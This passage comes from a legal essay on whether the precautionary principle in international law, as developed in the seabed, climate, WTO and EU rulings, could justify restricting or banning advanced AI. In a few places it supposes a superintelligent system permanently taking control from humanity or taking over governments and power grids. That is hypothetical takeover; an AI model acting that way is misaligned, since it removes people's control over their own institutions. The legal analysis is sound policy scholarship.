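When nobody has carried out an activity at scale, there is no record of its effects to serve as an indication of risk. The 2011 opinion does not list what other evidence would be acceptable. Before the hearing, the tribunal's Registrar had obtained a note from the Authority on the possible environmental impacts of seabed mining, but the judges did not decide which of those impacts were plausible or apply their test to any particular danger.

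Other comments in the opinion suggest what kind of reasoning the ITLOS judges would accept. They thought it reasonable to say that exploration is riskier than prospecting, and commercial mining riskier than exploration. They also described removing water from the minerals and dumping the unwanted material as among the most hazardous parts of the work. They had no results from commercial mining and reasoned instead from what the work would involve, much as the Convention's drafters had done when they listed drilling, dredging and the disposal of sediment as possible sources of harm. If that kind of reasoning is good enough to rank the risks, it should also be good enough to give a plausible indication of one.

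The judges had an advantage, however, because states had already agreed that seabed mining might do harm. *The Implementation of the Precautionary Approach by the International Seabed Authority* (Jaeckel 2017), a discussion paper for the Authority, describes a "presumption of harm" in the Convention and the regulations. An applicant has to show that its plan provides for effective protection of the marine environment, although this does not strictly reverse the burden of proof. States did reverse the burden for some other activities, such as large-scale driftnet fishing. They have no comparable agreement about superintelligence, so a government that doubts the danger can dispute whether there are any plausible indications of risk. A treaty could settle that in advance by naming the activities that states will treat as risky.

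Even then, someone has to decide what to do about the uncertainty. Jaeckel distinguishes what people know, what they do not know or merely assume, and the question "how safe do we want to play?" That question is about values, and better data will not settle it. Six years after the opinion, she found that applicants for exploration contracts did not have to identify the uncertainties in their plans. The Authority's expert commission had no guidance on how to respond to scientific uncertainty, and states had not agreed on how much harm was acceptable.

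One remedy she discusses is to adopt what the legal scholar Vern Walker calls "science policies", which are rules set in advance for how scientists should handle a particular kind of uncertainty. For seabed mining, such a rule might specify whether to assume that damage in a small trial will grow in proportion to the area mined. For AI, it might specify when dangerous behaviour in a weaker model counts as evidence about a stronger one that nobody has trained.

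## What the climate opinions of 2024 and 2025 added

The 2011 opinion came from one chamber of ITLOS and concerned one industry, so a government could have dismissed its test for evidence as specific to seabed mining. That became harder after three courts issued advisory opinions on climate change within about fourteen months. ITLOS gave its opinion on 21 May 2024, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its opinion on 3 July 2025, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave its opinion on 23 July 2025. All three concluded that states must meet a higher standard of due diligence than usual (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025, *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*). For anyone who wants to ban something before it is built, it matters whether the judges raised the standard because the science was uncertain or because it was settled.

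### The law of the sea tribunal

In ITLOS (2024), a commission of small island states asked what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires governments to do about greenhouse gases warming and acidifying the ocean. Article 194(1) of the Convention requires states to take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. The judges classified greenhouse gas emissions as pollution, so they had to decide what "necessary" means.

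The judges concluded that each state must determine the necessary measures objectively. Science plays a "crucial role" in this, but a state must also weigh other factors, such as international standards and its own means. This was a middle position between two groups of participants. Some argued that science alone determines which measures are necessary, so states must take every measure needed to keep warming to 1.5°C. Others replied that this would turn a scientific finding into a legal obligation.

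In paragraph 213 the judges added that "scientific certainty is not required" and that, where it is absent, states "must apply the precautionary approach" in regulating this kind of pollution. The Convention doesn't mention precaution, but the judges found it implicit in the Convention's definition of marine pollution, which covers potential as well as actual harmful effects. They had already said in paragraph 198 that a duty to prevent pollution necessarily applies to pollution that has not yet occurred. On this reasoning, a state can't object that a rule is premature merely because nothing has happened yet.

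Paragraph 242 links precaution to due diligence, as the 2011 opinion had done. Under that paragraph, a state fails in its duty if it disregards the risks of activities under its control or does "not adequately account for" them, even when the evidence about their probability and severity is insufficient. A government that commissioned a cursory study and filed it away might claim that it had not disregarded the risks, but it would have trouble claiming that it had adequately accounted for them.

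The judges probably meant the same paragraph to keep the 2011 opinion's threshold of "plausible indications", because they cited the paragraph of that opinion that contains the phrase and did not suggest that they were lowering the threshold. Their own paragraph does not repeat the phrase, so read alone it might seem to cover any imaginable risk.

### The Inter-American Court and irreversible damage

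Chile and Colombia had asked the Inter-American Court in January 2023 what human rights law requires in a climate emergency. More than 600 participants sent written observations, according to a press release (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). The judges adopted their opinion (OC-32/25 in Spanish, AO-32/25 in English) on 29 May 2025 and published it five weeks later.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already addressed precaution in a 2017 opinion on the environment. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, that opinion requires states to apply the precautionary principle as part of due diligence where serious or irreversible damage is at stake. In 2025 the court set an "enhanced" standard of due diligence for the climate emergency. Celorio (2025) calls this standard historic in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human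 Rights*. The judges relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), a summary by the human rights organisation CEJIL, reports that the judges called the IPCC's reports the most reliable scientific source. The judges also warned that warming above 1.5°C could push the climate past tipping points with irreversible effects.

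A majority of the judges also declared that a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, prohibits certain damage to the environment. A peremptory norm is one of the few fundamental rules that no treaty can override. Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025) quotes the majority's wording, which covers human conduct that "may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem". The judges based the norm on the principle of effectiveness, the idea that courts should interpret legal protections so that they work in practice. No international court had explicitly recognised such a norm before, and neither of the other courts attempted to.

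Paraphrases can easily drop the word "may". I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, for example, describes a ban on conduct "causing massive and irreversible harm", which would require someone to show that the conduct causes the harm. A ban on conduct that *may* do irreversible damage also covers cases in which the damage is only possible, so it is much closer to precaution. But the quoted wording of the norm does not specify how likely the damage has to be, and almost anything may have an irreversible effect if remote possibilities count. A court applying the norm would have to add some threshold of evidence.

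The prohibition also defines the forbidden conduct by its result and does not list any technology. Nobody has to describe a machine in advance, which McGinnis thought governments could not do for AI. But a developer or a mining company could read the prohibition and still not know whether its next project was lawful. A treaty that simply prohibited AI systems which may irreversibly harm humanity would have the same defect.

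The norm's legal standing is also in doubt. Another Verfassungsblog article calls it the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such, and a divided regional court cannot supply that acceptance. The opinion carries more weight within the region. Hunter and colleagues explain that many states there follow the doctrine of "conventionality control", which requires national authorities to act in line with the court's interpretations of the American Convention on Human Rights, including those in advisory opinions.

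### The International Court of Justice and the sliding standard of care

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ for its opinion after a campaign that students from the Pacific islands started. The opinion is only the fifth of the court's 29 advisory opinions that the judges adopted unanimously, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*. Twelve separate opinions accompany it.

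The International Court of Justice held that custom obliges every state to prevent significant environmental harm, and that this duty covers the global climate as well as damage to a neighbour. It rejected the argument of several large emitters, including the United States, Japan and Saudi Arabia, that the climate treaties were the only law that applied. It also rejected the view of some participants that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as fumes drifting over a border. The opinion therefore rules out the argument that a danger falls outside the duty because it is spread across the world and has many causes.

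The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, and the judges said in paragraph 274 that this may be so even if "no harm has yet been caused". Under paragraph 275, the standard of care becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more probable or more serious. States must take account of the risks that current activities might pose in the long term.

The judges required an assessment of probability and severity "combined" but gave no formula for combining them. Suppose one factory has a 50% chance of a spill that would foul ten kilometres of a neighbour's river, and another has a 1% chance of a spill that would foul five hundred. If a government multiplies probability by damage, it gets five kilometres in both cases and takes equal care over each. It could also reasonably take more care over the second factory, because the neighbour might never recover from the larger spill. Multiplication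 gives strange results for the worst dangers, because human extinction would be so bad that even a minuscule probability of it would call for extreme care. Anyone who could imagine a route to extinction could then demand almost any measure.

It is less clear what to do when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. Paragraph 275 leaves some room for such cases because it refers to the "probability or foreseeability" of harm, and people can foresee a type of accident without being able to estimate how likely it is. Still, a government would find it hard to place such a danger on a scale from unlikely to likely.

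In paragraph 283, the judges said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm, so a government may not keep the probability unknown by failing to investigate. Customary law places this duty on the state itself. But a poor state that cannot obtain or use the relevant science may be excused for failing to take preventive measures. The seabed judges had been stricter with developing countries.

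The judges ranked precaution below prevention. They treated the duty to prevent harm and the duty to cooperate as customary obligations. In paragraph 161 they listed the "precautionary approach or principle" among several guiding principles for interpreting other rules, and in paragraph 178 they said that these principles are not standalone obligations within the climate treaties. (They did not regard the polluter-pays principle as part of the applicable law.) A state that accuses another of recklessness should therefore base its claim on the duty to prevent harm and use precaution to argue what that duty requires.

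Paragraphs 293 and 294 of the ICJ's 2025 opinion say that states "are required" to take appropriate measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm. Under scientific uncertainty, the language is weaker: states "should" not refrain from preventive action or delay it. But the judges then agreed with "the conclusion reached by ITLOS" that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks. The citation is to paragraph 131 of the 2011 seabed opinion, not to the 2024 ITLOS climate opinion, which the ICJ cites often elsewhere. The ICJ thus took a test that a specialised chamber had devised for sponsors of seabed mining and applied it to the general duty to prevent environmental harm.

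Under paragraph 274, the duty to prevent harm arises only when there is a risk, but it remains unclear whether plausible indications of a risk are enough. Suppose laboratory work has led biologists to suspect that a new coastal industry would poison a neighbouring country's fish, but nobody has shown that the risk is real. If plausible indications are enough to trigger the duty, the state hosting the industry must already act. If precaution affects only how careful a state must be once the duty has arisen, it does not help the neighbour, because the two countries disagree about whether the risk exists.

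The text supports both readings. The judges say that a state that ignores plausible indications has failed in its duty, which implies that such indications are enough for the duty to arise. But they end paragraph 294 by saying that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out the required standard of conduct, which sounds like a rule for applying a duty that already exists.

According to Shrivastava (2025) in *The ICJ's Caution Regarding Precaution*, Judge Hilary Charlesworth wrote in her separate opinion that precaution applies while the science is uncertain, and prevention applies later, once there is a risk of significant harm. The same activity can therefore move from one to the other as evidence comes in. Charlesworth also related precaution to the duty to assess environmental impacts in advance. She and Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf both criticised the court's phrase "approach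 or principle" as ambiguous. Shrivastava thinks the court probably chose it because states disagreed so widely about the legal status of precaution.

### Technologies that carry risks of their own

A government trying to reduce one danger may create another. In paragraph 285, the ICJ judges said that states need to cooperate and share technical knowledge, partly to reduce the chance that a measure against climate change will itself cause significant cross-border harm. In paragraph 286, they said that states are expected to use readily available technologies that can address a risk, but to use them "with prudence and caution" when they "pose further risks". They added that a technology's cost may be crucial in deciding what a state can reasonably do.

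ITLOS had used the same phrase in its tuna and MOX orders, but the ICJ did not explain what it requires here. The court's sentence is about how states use a risky technology, which implies that they may sometimes use one. The judges could have told states to avoid such technologies, but did not.

The obvious candidate is geoengineering, which means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Many states had raised it with the court. Russia and Kuwait suggested that some forms might be acceptable ways to limit climate change, but most of the states that discussed it were opposed. Vanuatu, Mauritius and the African Union argued that geoengineering could itself violate the duty of due diligence, because that duty includes precaution. Neither the opinion nor any of the judges' separate texts mentions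 geoengineering by name.

Shrivastava nevertheless reads paragraph 286 as a signal that geoengineering could amount to a wrongful act, even though the court did not prohibit it. He notes that the paragraph's last sentence closely resembles what the opposing states had argued. His reading seems fair, but the paragraph is general enough to cover a hydroelectric dam as well. ITLOS had been more direct in 2024. Its judges said in paragraph 231 that geoengineering at sea would violate the Convention if it turned one type of pollution into another, and that states might also have to control pollution from the technologies involved.

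Some specialists think the law is already too hostile to such technologies. A University of Chicago consultant, writing for SRM360, a site about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, objects to a legal outlook that leaves little room for using one interference with the climate to offset a worse one. He expects that treaties and state practice would have to change considerably before the law could accommodate this. The conflict he describes is a problem for any precautionary rule. If warming and the proposed remedy could both be catastrophic, lack of certainty is no excuse for neglecting either danger, and the precautionary approach does not determine which one to accept. Developers of advanced AI could similarly argue that their systems may help to cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Under paragraph 286, that argument would not entitle them to disregard their systems' own risks, but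 it would give them some basis for resisting a complete ban.

### What precaution decided about the climate

The judges hardly needed the precautionary approach to reach their main conclusions. The International Court of Justice called the risk of significant harm to the climate system "indisputably established" (paragraph 137) and found that accumulated emissions are already causing such harm (paragraph 278). It relied on these findings when it called the standard of due diligence "stringent". ITLOS also called its standard stringent because the best available science showed a high risk of serious and irreversible harm.

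The general duty to cut emissions doesn't depend on precaution in either opinion. Without the paragraphs on precaution, the duty to prevent harm would still apply, since it covers established risks, and the standard would still be stringent, since the judges derived it from the science. States would still have to regulate companies, enforce the rules and assess major projects. Precaution might matter for details, such as when a particular tipping point will arrive.

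Even where ITLOS stressed precaution, it did so because the scientific evidence was strong, whereas precaution usually makes up for missing evidence. In paragraph 213, the judges said that the approach is "all the more necessary" because of the serious and irreversible damage that the best available science attributes to these emissions.

The tribunals could rely on the science because hardly anyone disputed it. Most participants before ITLOS accepted the IPCC's reports as authoritative. In an essay excerpted by Hunter and colleagues, Picolotti, Zaelke and Super argue that following the best available science has become a legal standard, because the risks of climate change are scientifically measurable. They welcome this as progress for climate law. But such a standard doesn't strengthen the case for acting on dangers that scientists cannot yet measure, and may even make that case look weaker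 by comparison.

### Harms that are still conjectural

The opinions can plausibly be read in two ways on harms that nobody has demonstrated. On the narrow reading, they add almost nothing. The judges had proven harm in front of them, so their remarks about uncertainty did not affect the outcome. Their strictest language concerns harm that generally recognised evidence shows to be highly probable. The ICJ declined to make precaution a freestanding duty and tied the standard of care to probability, so states might have to do very little about a danger of unknown probability. A government that doubted the risks of superintelligence could accept the ICJ's opinion in full and still say that the climate case was different.

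On the broad view, the judges stated general rules and then applied them to an easy case. The ICJ wrote about the duty to prevent harm to the environment as a whole, and approved the plausible-indications test without limiting it to greenhouse gases. It also made severity count alongside probability, which would have been unnecessary if only likely harms mattered. Vanuatu and its allies used much the same reasoning to argue that due diligence already restrains geoengineering, whose large-scale effects remain uncertain. Those who fear advanced AI could say that loss of human control is at least as serious as anything the judges considered, so even weak evidence calls for considerable care.

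The broad view is more convincing about whether a state has any duty. The test would be useless if it applied only to proven harms, and the ICJ had no reason to endorse it if the court wanted to cover climate change alone. But the narrow view is more convincing about how much the duty requires, because no court has yet used the sliding standard to tell a state what to do about a grave danger of unknown probability. The requirements that best fit such a danger are those that help states learn about it, through research, advance assessment and, in some cases, consultation with other states. All of this law concerns harm to the environment, which a danger from AI may not involve.

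Neither view leads easily to a duty to ban. The harm from greenhouse gases was established and the standard was stringent, yet ITLOS said in paragraph 199 that states had to reduce this pollution, with a view to eventually preventing it, but did not have to end it immediately. It is hard to see how a suspected harm could automatically require an immediate stop when this proven one did not.

Supporters of a ban can reply with Druzin and colleagues' point that climate change allows trial and error, while superintelligence may not. The damage from emissions grows with each additional tonne, so gradual reduction does some good. If one superintelligent system could permanently take control from humanity, reducing the number of such systems from ten to three would not help much. A ban might then be the only appropriate measure. That argument depends on showing that the danger is all-or-nothing,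 a question the judges did not have to consider in the climate opinions.

Later cases may clarify some of this. According to Verfassungsblog, the Inter-American Court carried the due diligence doctrine of its 2017 opinion into binding judgments sooner than expected. Courts have also begun to discuss the three climate opinions, and Hunter and colleagues added recent decisions to their supplement in August 2026. They cite the Grantham Research Institute's count of more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries, 249 of them filed in 2025, so judges will have many chances to use the opinions. But most of those cases will involve the same established science, so a dispute over geoengineering would test precaution better than another one over coal.

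A fourth opinion may come from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the court to clarify what the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights requires of states in the climate crisis, and the request was still pending in August 2026. The request focuses on adaptation to climate change, a fair transition for workers and communities, and public participation. The court could answer these questions without deciding how states should treat an unproven harm.

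## Whom precaution binds, and whether it reaches beyond the environment

The climate opinions dealt with environmental harm, which many treaties already cover. Few treaties deal with AI, and the harm people fear from it may not be environmental. Anyone who wants to use precaution against an AI capability therefore has to show that precaution binds states even without a treaty on the subject, and that it covers harm outside the environment. A lawyer can consistently accept one claim and reject the other.

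### The evidence for a customary rule

Almost every state has joined some treaty that contains the precautionary approach, if only the 1992 climate convention. But a treaty clause applies only to that treaty's subject, so a promise to take precautions over greenhouse gases doesn't oblige a government to take them over anything else. A customary rule would cover the subjects that treaties leave out.

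The main evidence for such a rule is how often states have written precaution into treaties. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois list agreements on the Rhine, on water and health, and on transport in the Alps, among others. In 2011 the ITLOS judges saw a "trend" towards custom, based on the growing number of such texts. Some scholars think the process is complete. In a 1997 article quoted by Druzin and colleagues, McIntyre and Mosedale wrote that precaution "has indeed crystallised into a norm of customary international law". Druzin and colleagues also quote a textbook by Sands, Peel and two co-authors, who find enough state practice for "a strong argument" that the principle is customary.

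A few judges have supported the view that precaution is customary law. Pedersen (2014), in *From Abundance to Indeterminacy*, quotes Geoffrey Palmer, who wrote in the 1995 French nuclear tests case that precaution "may now be" a principle of customary law. In 2006, at an early stage of the *Pulp Mills* case, Raúl Vinuesa called it "a rule of law within general international law as it stands today". But both were ad hoc judges, each appointed for a single case by the party relying on precaution.

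The number of treaties is weaker evidence than it looks, since states may write a rule into a treaty because they think it would not bind them otherwise. Countries have signed many extradition treaties, for example, and nobody concludes that a state must extradite suspects without one. A clause's place in the treaty also matters. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* says of prevention that a reference in a preamble helps people interpret the treaty, while an operative provision binds the parties. The Convention on Biological Diversity has its wording on scientific certainty in the preamble.

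### Europe's two attempts at the WTO

In a dispute over beef, governments argued directly about whether precaution was customary law. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, had banned meat from animals treated with any of five growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require such a ban to rest on a risk assessment. The EC replied that precaution was a customary rule, or at least a general principle of law, so scientists did not all have to agree about the risk.

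The United States denied that precaution was customary law and called it more an "approach" than a "principle". Canada said it was not yet part of international law, but conceded that it was "an emerging principle of law" which might become a general principle. Pedersen notes that even individual EC member states had argued against customary status.

In *EC Hormones* (January 1998), the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, found it "less than clear" that states had widely accepted precaution as customary law (paragraph 123). It considered it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide the question. It could reject the EC's argument without doing so because precaution, whatever its status, did not override the explicit requirement of a risk assessment in the trade agreement at issue. The agreement separately allows temporary measures when evidence is insufficient,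 but the EC had chosen not to invoke that provision.

The EC tried again in *EC Biotech*, a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about genetically modified products. The panel found that the EC had applied a de facto moratorium on approving such products from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The EC argued that precaution had "by now" become a fully-fledged principle of international law. In paragraph 7.88 of its report, the panel answered that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised it as one. The panel too declined to decide the question. It noted that most of the supporting treaties and national laws were environmental, that the principle's content remained uncertain and that scholars were divided. The sceptics it cited included McGinnis, the law professor who later argued against banning AI research.

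The panel's reasoning was partly circular, since one of its reasons for not deciding the question was that no authoritative decision existed. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois compare the question to a hot potato that international courts pass to one another, each refusing to rule because the others have not. The courts' silence is therefore poor evidence that states reject the rule.

The American objection is more serious for AI because many of the most advanced AI developers are American. Under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that openly and consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming is not bound by it. The United States might therefore claim an exemption even if precaution became customary law for everyone else. It would have to show that its objections had been consistent, which is harder because it accepted Principle 15 in 1992.

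### Why scholars reach opposite answers

Pedersen divides the scholars into a "custom camp" and a "no-custom camp", and thinks both misunderstand precaution and customary law. He accuses the custom camp of "precaution spotting", or counting each appearance of the idea as further support for a single norm. The no-custom camp, in his view, overlooks the difference between a rule and a standard. A speed limit is a rule because it fixes in advance what drivers must do, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because what it requires depends on the road and the weather. The many inconsistent formulations of precaution are a serious problem if it has to be a rule, but some variation is normal for a standard.

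The ICJ has accepted duties of this looser kind. In *Pulp Mills* it held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that could seriously affect another country, but does not specify what the assessment must contain. Vagueness alone therefore can't disqualify precaution. Pedersen's "perhaps cynical" explanation for the difference in treatment is that the ICJ has confirmed the duty to assess but has not yet confirmed precaution.

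The camps also disagree about what makes a rule customary. A researcher who looks mainly at conduct, asking whether governments hold back from profitable but poorly understood activities when no treaty requires it, may find little restraint. Another who looks mainly at declarations, starting with Rio and the texts that repeat it, may find plenty of endorsement without either of them having misread the evidence. Pedersen concludes that lawyers should accept more than one way of identifying custom.

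This explains the disagreement but does little to resolve it, because a government that dislikes precaution will choose the method based on conduct, and no one can easily prove it wrong. Pedersen quotes the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky's warning that a government lawyer who based predictions on the supposed norms of customary environmental law would commit "malpractice". The choice of method matters especially for a new technology, because governments can issue a declaration within months, while a record of conduct takes years to build.

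### What the ICJ left open

The ICJ called precaution a guiding principle, which does not rule out that it is also custom. In paragraph 142 of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges described the duty to cooperate as both a guiding principle and custom. They could have said the same of precaution, but in paragraph 158 they only quoted Principle 15 and linked it to the climate treaties. They therefore avoided deciding whether precaution is a customary rule in its own right.

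It also made that question less important for environmental harm. In 2019 Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois had argued that precaution is binding because of its place within another duty:

1. Customary law requires states to exercise due diligence.
2. Precaution is part of due diligence.
3. Customary law therefore requires precaution.

Step 2 originally rested on the 2011 seabed opinion, whose reasoning seemed intended to apply only to the marine environment. The ICJ has since accepted step 2 for the whole duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. If the court is right, a state that hosts a dangerous chemical industry cannot ignore plausible indications of risk just because it never signed a precautionary treaty.

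The ICJ treated precaution as part of due diligence in preventing environmental harm, so its reasoning does not establish a duty of precaution against other kinds of danger. A freestanding customary rule might, depending on its wording. The ICJ left open whether such a rule exists, and the answer still matters to those who want to apply precaution to AI.

### Precaution as a general principle of law

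Precaution might also bind states as a general principle of law, which requires recognition by legal systems rather than consistent state conduct. The WTO panel considered this possibility in *EC Biotech*. The national examples before it included a decision of India's Supreme Court and a 1993 Colombian statute that requires the authorities to apply the precautionary principle. But two countries are a small sample, and the panel noted that countries again used the principle mostly in environmental law.

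Druzin and colleagues base their case on this source. They observe that the United States and the European Union adopted precaution at home before it spread to international law, and that it now appears in treaties on several subjects. But much of the authority they cite for calling it a general principle of international environmental law concerns custom, including the seabed judges' "trend", McIntyre and Mosedale's article and the textbook by Sands and others. Those texts support the claim that precaution has legal force, but they do not show that legal systems generally recognise it, let alone outside environmental law. The same evidence better supports Canada's more cautious position in *EC Hormones*, that such a principle was emerging.

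### Food, medicines and modified organisms

Druzin and colleagues also quote the main scholarly statement against applying precaution more widely. In 2007 Arie Trouwborst wrote that "in general international law as it stands", the reach of the principle "is restricted to the environment". But he also argued in the same article that states must take effective and proportional action where there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible environmental harm.

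Principle 15 supports him, since it begins with "In order to protect the environment" and ends with "environmental degradation". The Appellate Body similarly said in *EC Hormones* that precaution, "at least outside the field of international environmental law, still awaits authoritative formulation". Sands and his co-authors, however, see support for the principle across a wide range of subjects. States and courts have used it for food, medicines and biotechnology, but each extension has limits.

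The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health covers risks such as contaminants in food. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that precaution "finds reflection" in the agreement's provision on temporary measures and in governments' right to choose more protection than international standards provide. It added that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where people might die. This gives members some freedom to restrict trade but does not oblige them to.

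The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, comes closest to regulating a technology as such. It applies to living organisms modified with modern biotechnology. A maize plant with an inserted gene falls under it, while a conventionally bred plant with the same trait does not. Whether the Protocol's procedures apply therefore depends on how the plant was made, and nobody has to prove first that it is harmful. An AI treaty could similarly cover systems trained in a certain way or at a certain scale.

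Article 10(6) of the Protocol deals with organisms that an importer plans to release into the environment, such as seeds for planting. Scientific uncertainty about the extent of possible harm to biodiversity "shall not prevent" the importing country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11(8) contains a parallel rule for organisms that people will eat, feed to animals or process. In both cases the country may also consider risks to human health. Like the WTO agreement, these articles permit action but do not require it. They concern imports of particular organisms and leave a country free to develop modified crops at home.

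In *EC Biotech*, the EC asked the WTO panel to take the Protocol into account when interpreting WTO law, but the panel found this neither necessary nor appropriate. The United States had not joined the Protocol. An agreement on AI among cautious countries could face the same difficulty in a trade dispute with a country that had not joined it.

EU law takes precaution furthest. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming medicines, an EU court acknowledged that the EU's founding treaty mentions precaution only under environmental policy, but held that the principle "is broader in scope". According to Druzin and colleagues, the court recognised it as a general principle of EU law that protects health, consumer safety and the environment in every area of EU activity. The court also treated it as a duty, requiring the authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks. A dangerous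 AI product could plausibly fall within consumer safety. But a general principle of EU law does not bind China or the United States.

The European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about pollution from a gold mine. It ruled that Romania had violated the right to private and family life because the authorities had not seriously assessed the risks or informed the public. The ruling extended precaution from environmental law to human rights law. The danger still came from pollution, so the case does not show that the principle covers every kind of harm.

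*Tătar* is also a weaker precedent than its wording suggests. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois found that the human rights court had shortened a quotation from a 1997 ICJ judgment about dams on the Danube. The ICJ had recognised that "both Parties agree", meaning Hungary and Slovakia, on the need for precautionary measures. As shortened, the quotation seems to show the ICJ itself recognising that need, which is closer to a statement of law. Pedersen adds that the human rights court had not built on the reasoning in later cases.

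Druzin and colleagues argue more generally for the broad view. They say precaution was always meant to protect people, because the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns" and its 1972 predecessor, the Stockholm Declaration, mentions the right to life. That is true, but a law does not cover everything that would serve its purpose. Speed limits also protect human life, but they do not regulate surgery. The extensions to food and medicines are better evidence, because they show that governments and courts found the idea useful elsewhere. But they also show that outside environmental law, precaution has so far needed a treaty or a regional legal order to make it binding. Trouwborst's view therefore remains the safer account of general international law.

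### What each view would mean for AI

Even on the narrow view, precaution applies to environmental harm that involves AI. A state would have to consider plausible indications that an AI system controlling a chemical plant might poison a river across the border. Precaution would also cover some catastrophes. The ICJ has described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings", including future generations, and an AI system that made large areas uninhabitable would damage the environment on any definition. A system that took over governments and power grids without harming forests or rivers would be much harder to include, even though many people would consider it just as bad.

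For dangers of that second kind, states would have to write precaution into a new treaty. The treaty could follow the Cartagena Protocol and let each country refuse AI systems from abroad while the evidence remained uncertain. It could also go further and ban the development of some systems. Without such a treaty, a government could cite the environmental precedents as a sensible example, but it could not accuse another state of breaking a general duty of precaution.

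If the broad view is right and precaution binds states under general international law, a state could not disregard plausible indications of serious danger from AI merely because it had signed no treaty on the subject. It would have to investigate the danger and take appropriate measures, though these might fall well short of a ban.

Even then, the rule would be of limited use to a country defending its refusal of a foreign AI service in a trade dispute. The Appellate Body held in *EC Hormones* that precaution does not override the explicit terms of an agreement. If a trade agreement required a risk assessment for such a refusal, the country would still have to produce one.

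## Limits on how far a precautionary measure may go

A country may have to produce more than a risk assessment to justify a precautionary measure. Even where precaution plainly applies, treaties and courts limit how costly, broad and long-lasting the measure may be, so a government with reasonable fears can still lose its case if the measure goes too far.

In March 2024 the UK closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat. The EU complained that this broke their trade agreement, and a tribunal ruled on the dispute on 28 April 2025, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025). The UK government reports that both closures were found to be based on the best available science, but that only the Scottish one was found to be proportionate. LexisNexis'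 *EU–UK TCA arbitration upholds North Sea sandeel ban* (2025) describes the English fault as procedural, which suggests that a government has to weigh the effects of a ban properly before adopting it, however good its science.

### From lowest cost to proportionality

Like Principle 15, Article 3(3) of the 1992 climate convention calls for cost-effective measures, and it adds that they should "ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost". Under both texts, the test is which measure achieves a given aim at the lowest cost, so a ban fails if a licensing scheme would reduce the danger as much for less. But if only a ban would work, it passes almost regardless of its cost, because there is no cheaper alternative.

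Proportionality requires weighing a measure's protection against its disadvantages. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance described it as a general principle of EU law. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Where several measures would work, the authorities must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Jaeckel applies the same idea to seabed mining. She says protective measures should be no more restrictive than necessary, and that regulators should look for side effects the measures might cause.

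The weight that cost should carry was already in dispute when the EU drew up its guidelines. In January 2000 the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, urged the European Commission not to limit precaution for financial reasons, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). About a week later, the Commission issued its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which remains the most detailed official list of limits. It requires regulators to examine costs, but defines costs broadly and gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

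The Commission's guidelines start before any measure is chosen. Someone has to identify the possible harm, and scientists have to evaluate it as completely as they can and state what remains uncertain. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may decide to do nothing, or to fund research or warn the public. If they do restrict the activity, the Commission expects the following of the measure:

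- **Proportionality.** The measure should match the level of protection the authorities have chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. Regulators should consider milder options that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits.
- **Non-discrimination.** Comparable situations should get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference. A country could not ban a foreign AI model as too dangerous and leave an equivalent domestic one on sale.
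- **Consistency.** The measure should be similar in scope and kind to those already in force in equivalent areas where the data are complete.
- **Costs and benefits.** Regulators should compare acting with not acting, over the short and the long term. They should include an economic analysis where one is feasible, but may also consider whether the public would accept each option.
- **Review.** The measure may stay as long as the data are inadequate and the risk is too high to impose on society. Regulators must re-examine it as the science develops.
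- **Further research.** Someone must be responsible for producing the missing evidence. The Commission would sometimes assign this to the producer, but not as a general rule.

The consistency requirement is hard to apply to a technology with no close parallel. A government considering a ban on self-improving AI would have to decide whether the equivalent area is ordinary software, which hardly any country requires a licence to develop, or research on dangerous viruses, which many countries control strictly.

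The Commission wrote that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. It added that when harm appears only ten or twenty years after exposure, it can be prevented only at the time of exposure, so regulators should count those later effects when they judge whether a quick restriction is proportionate. However, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts agree precaution does not in itself call for bans. It found no agreement on how to decide when precautionary measures are justified.

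### Pfizer and the hypothetical risk

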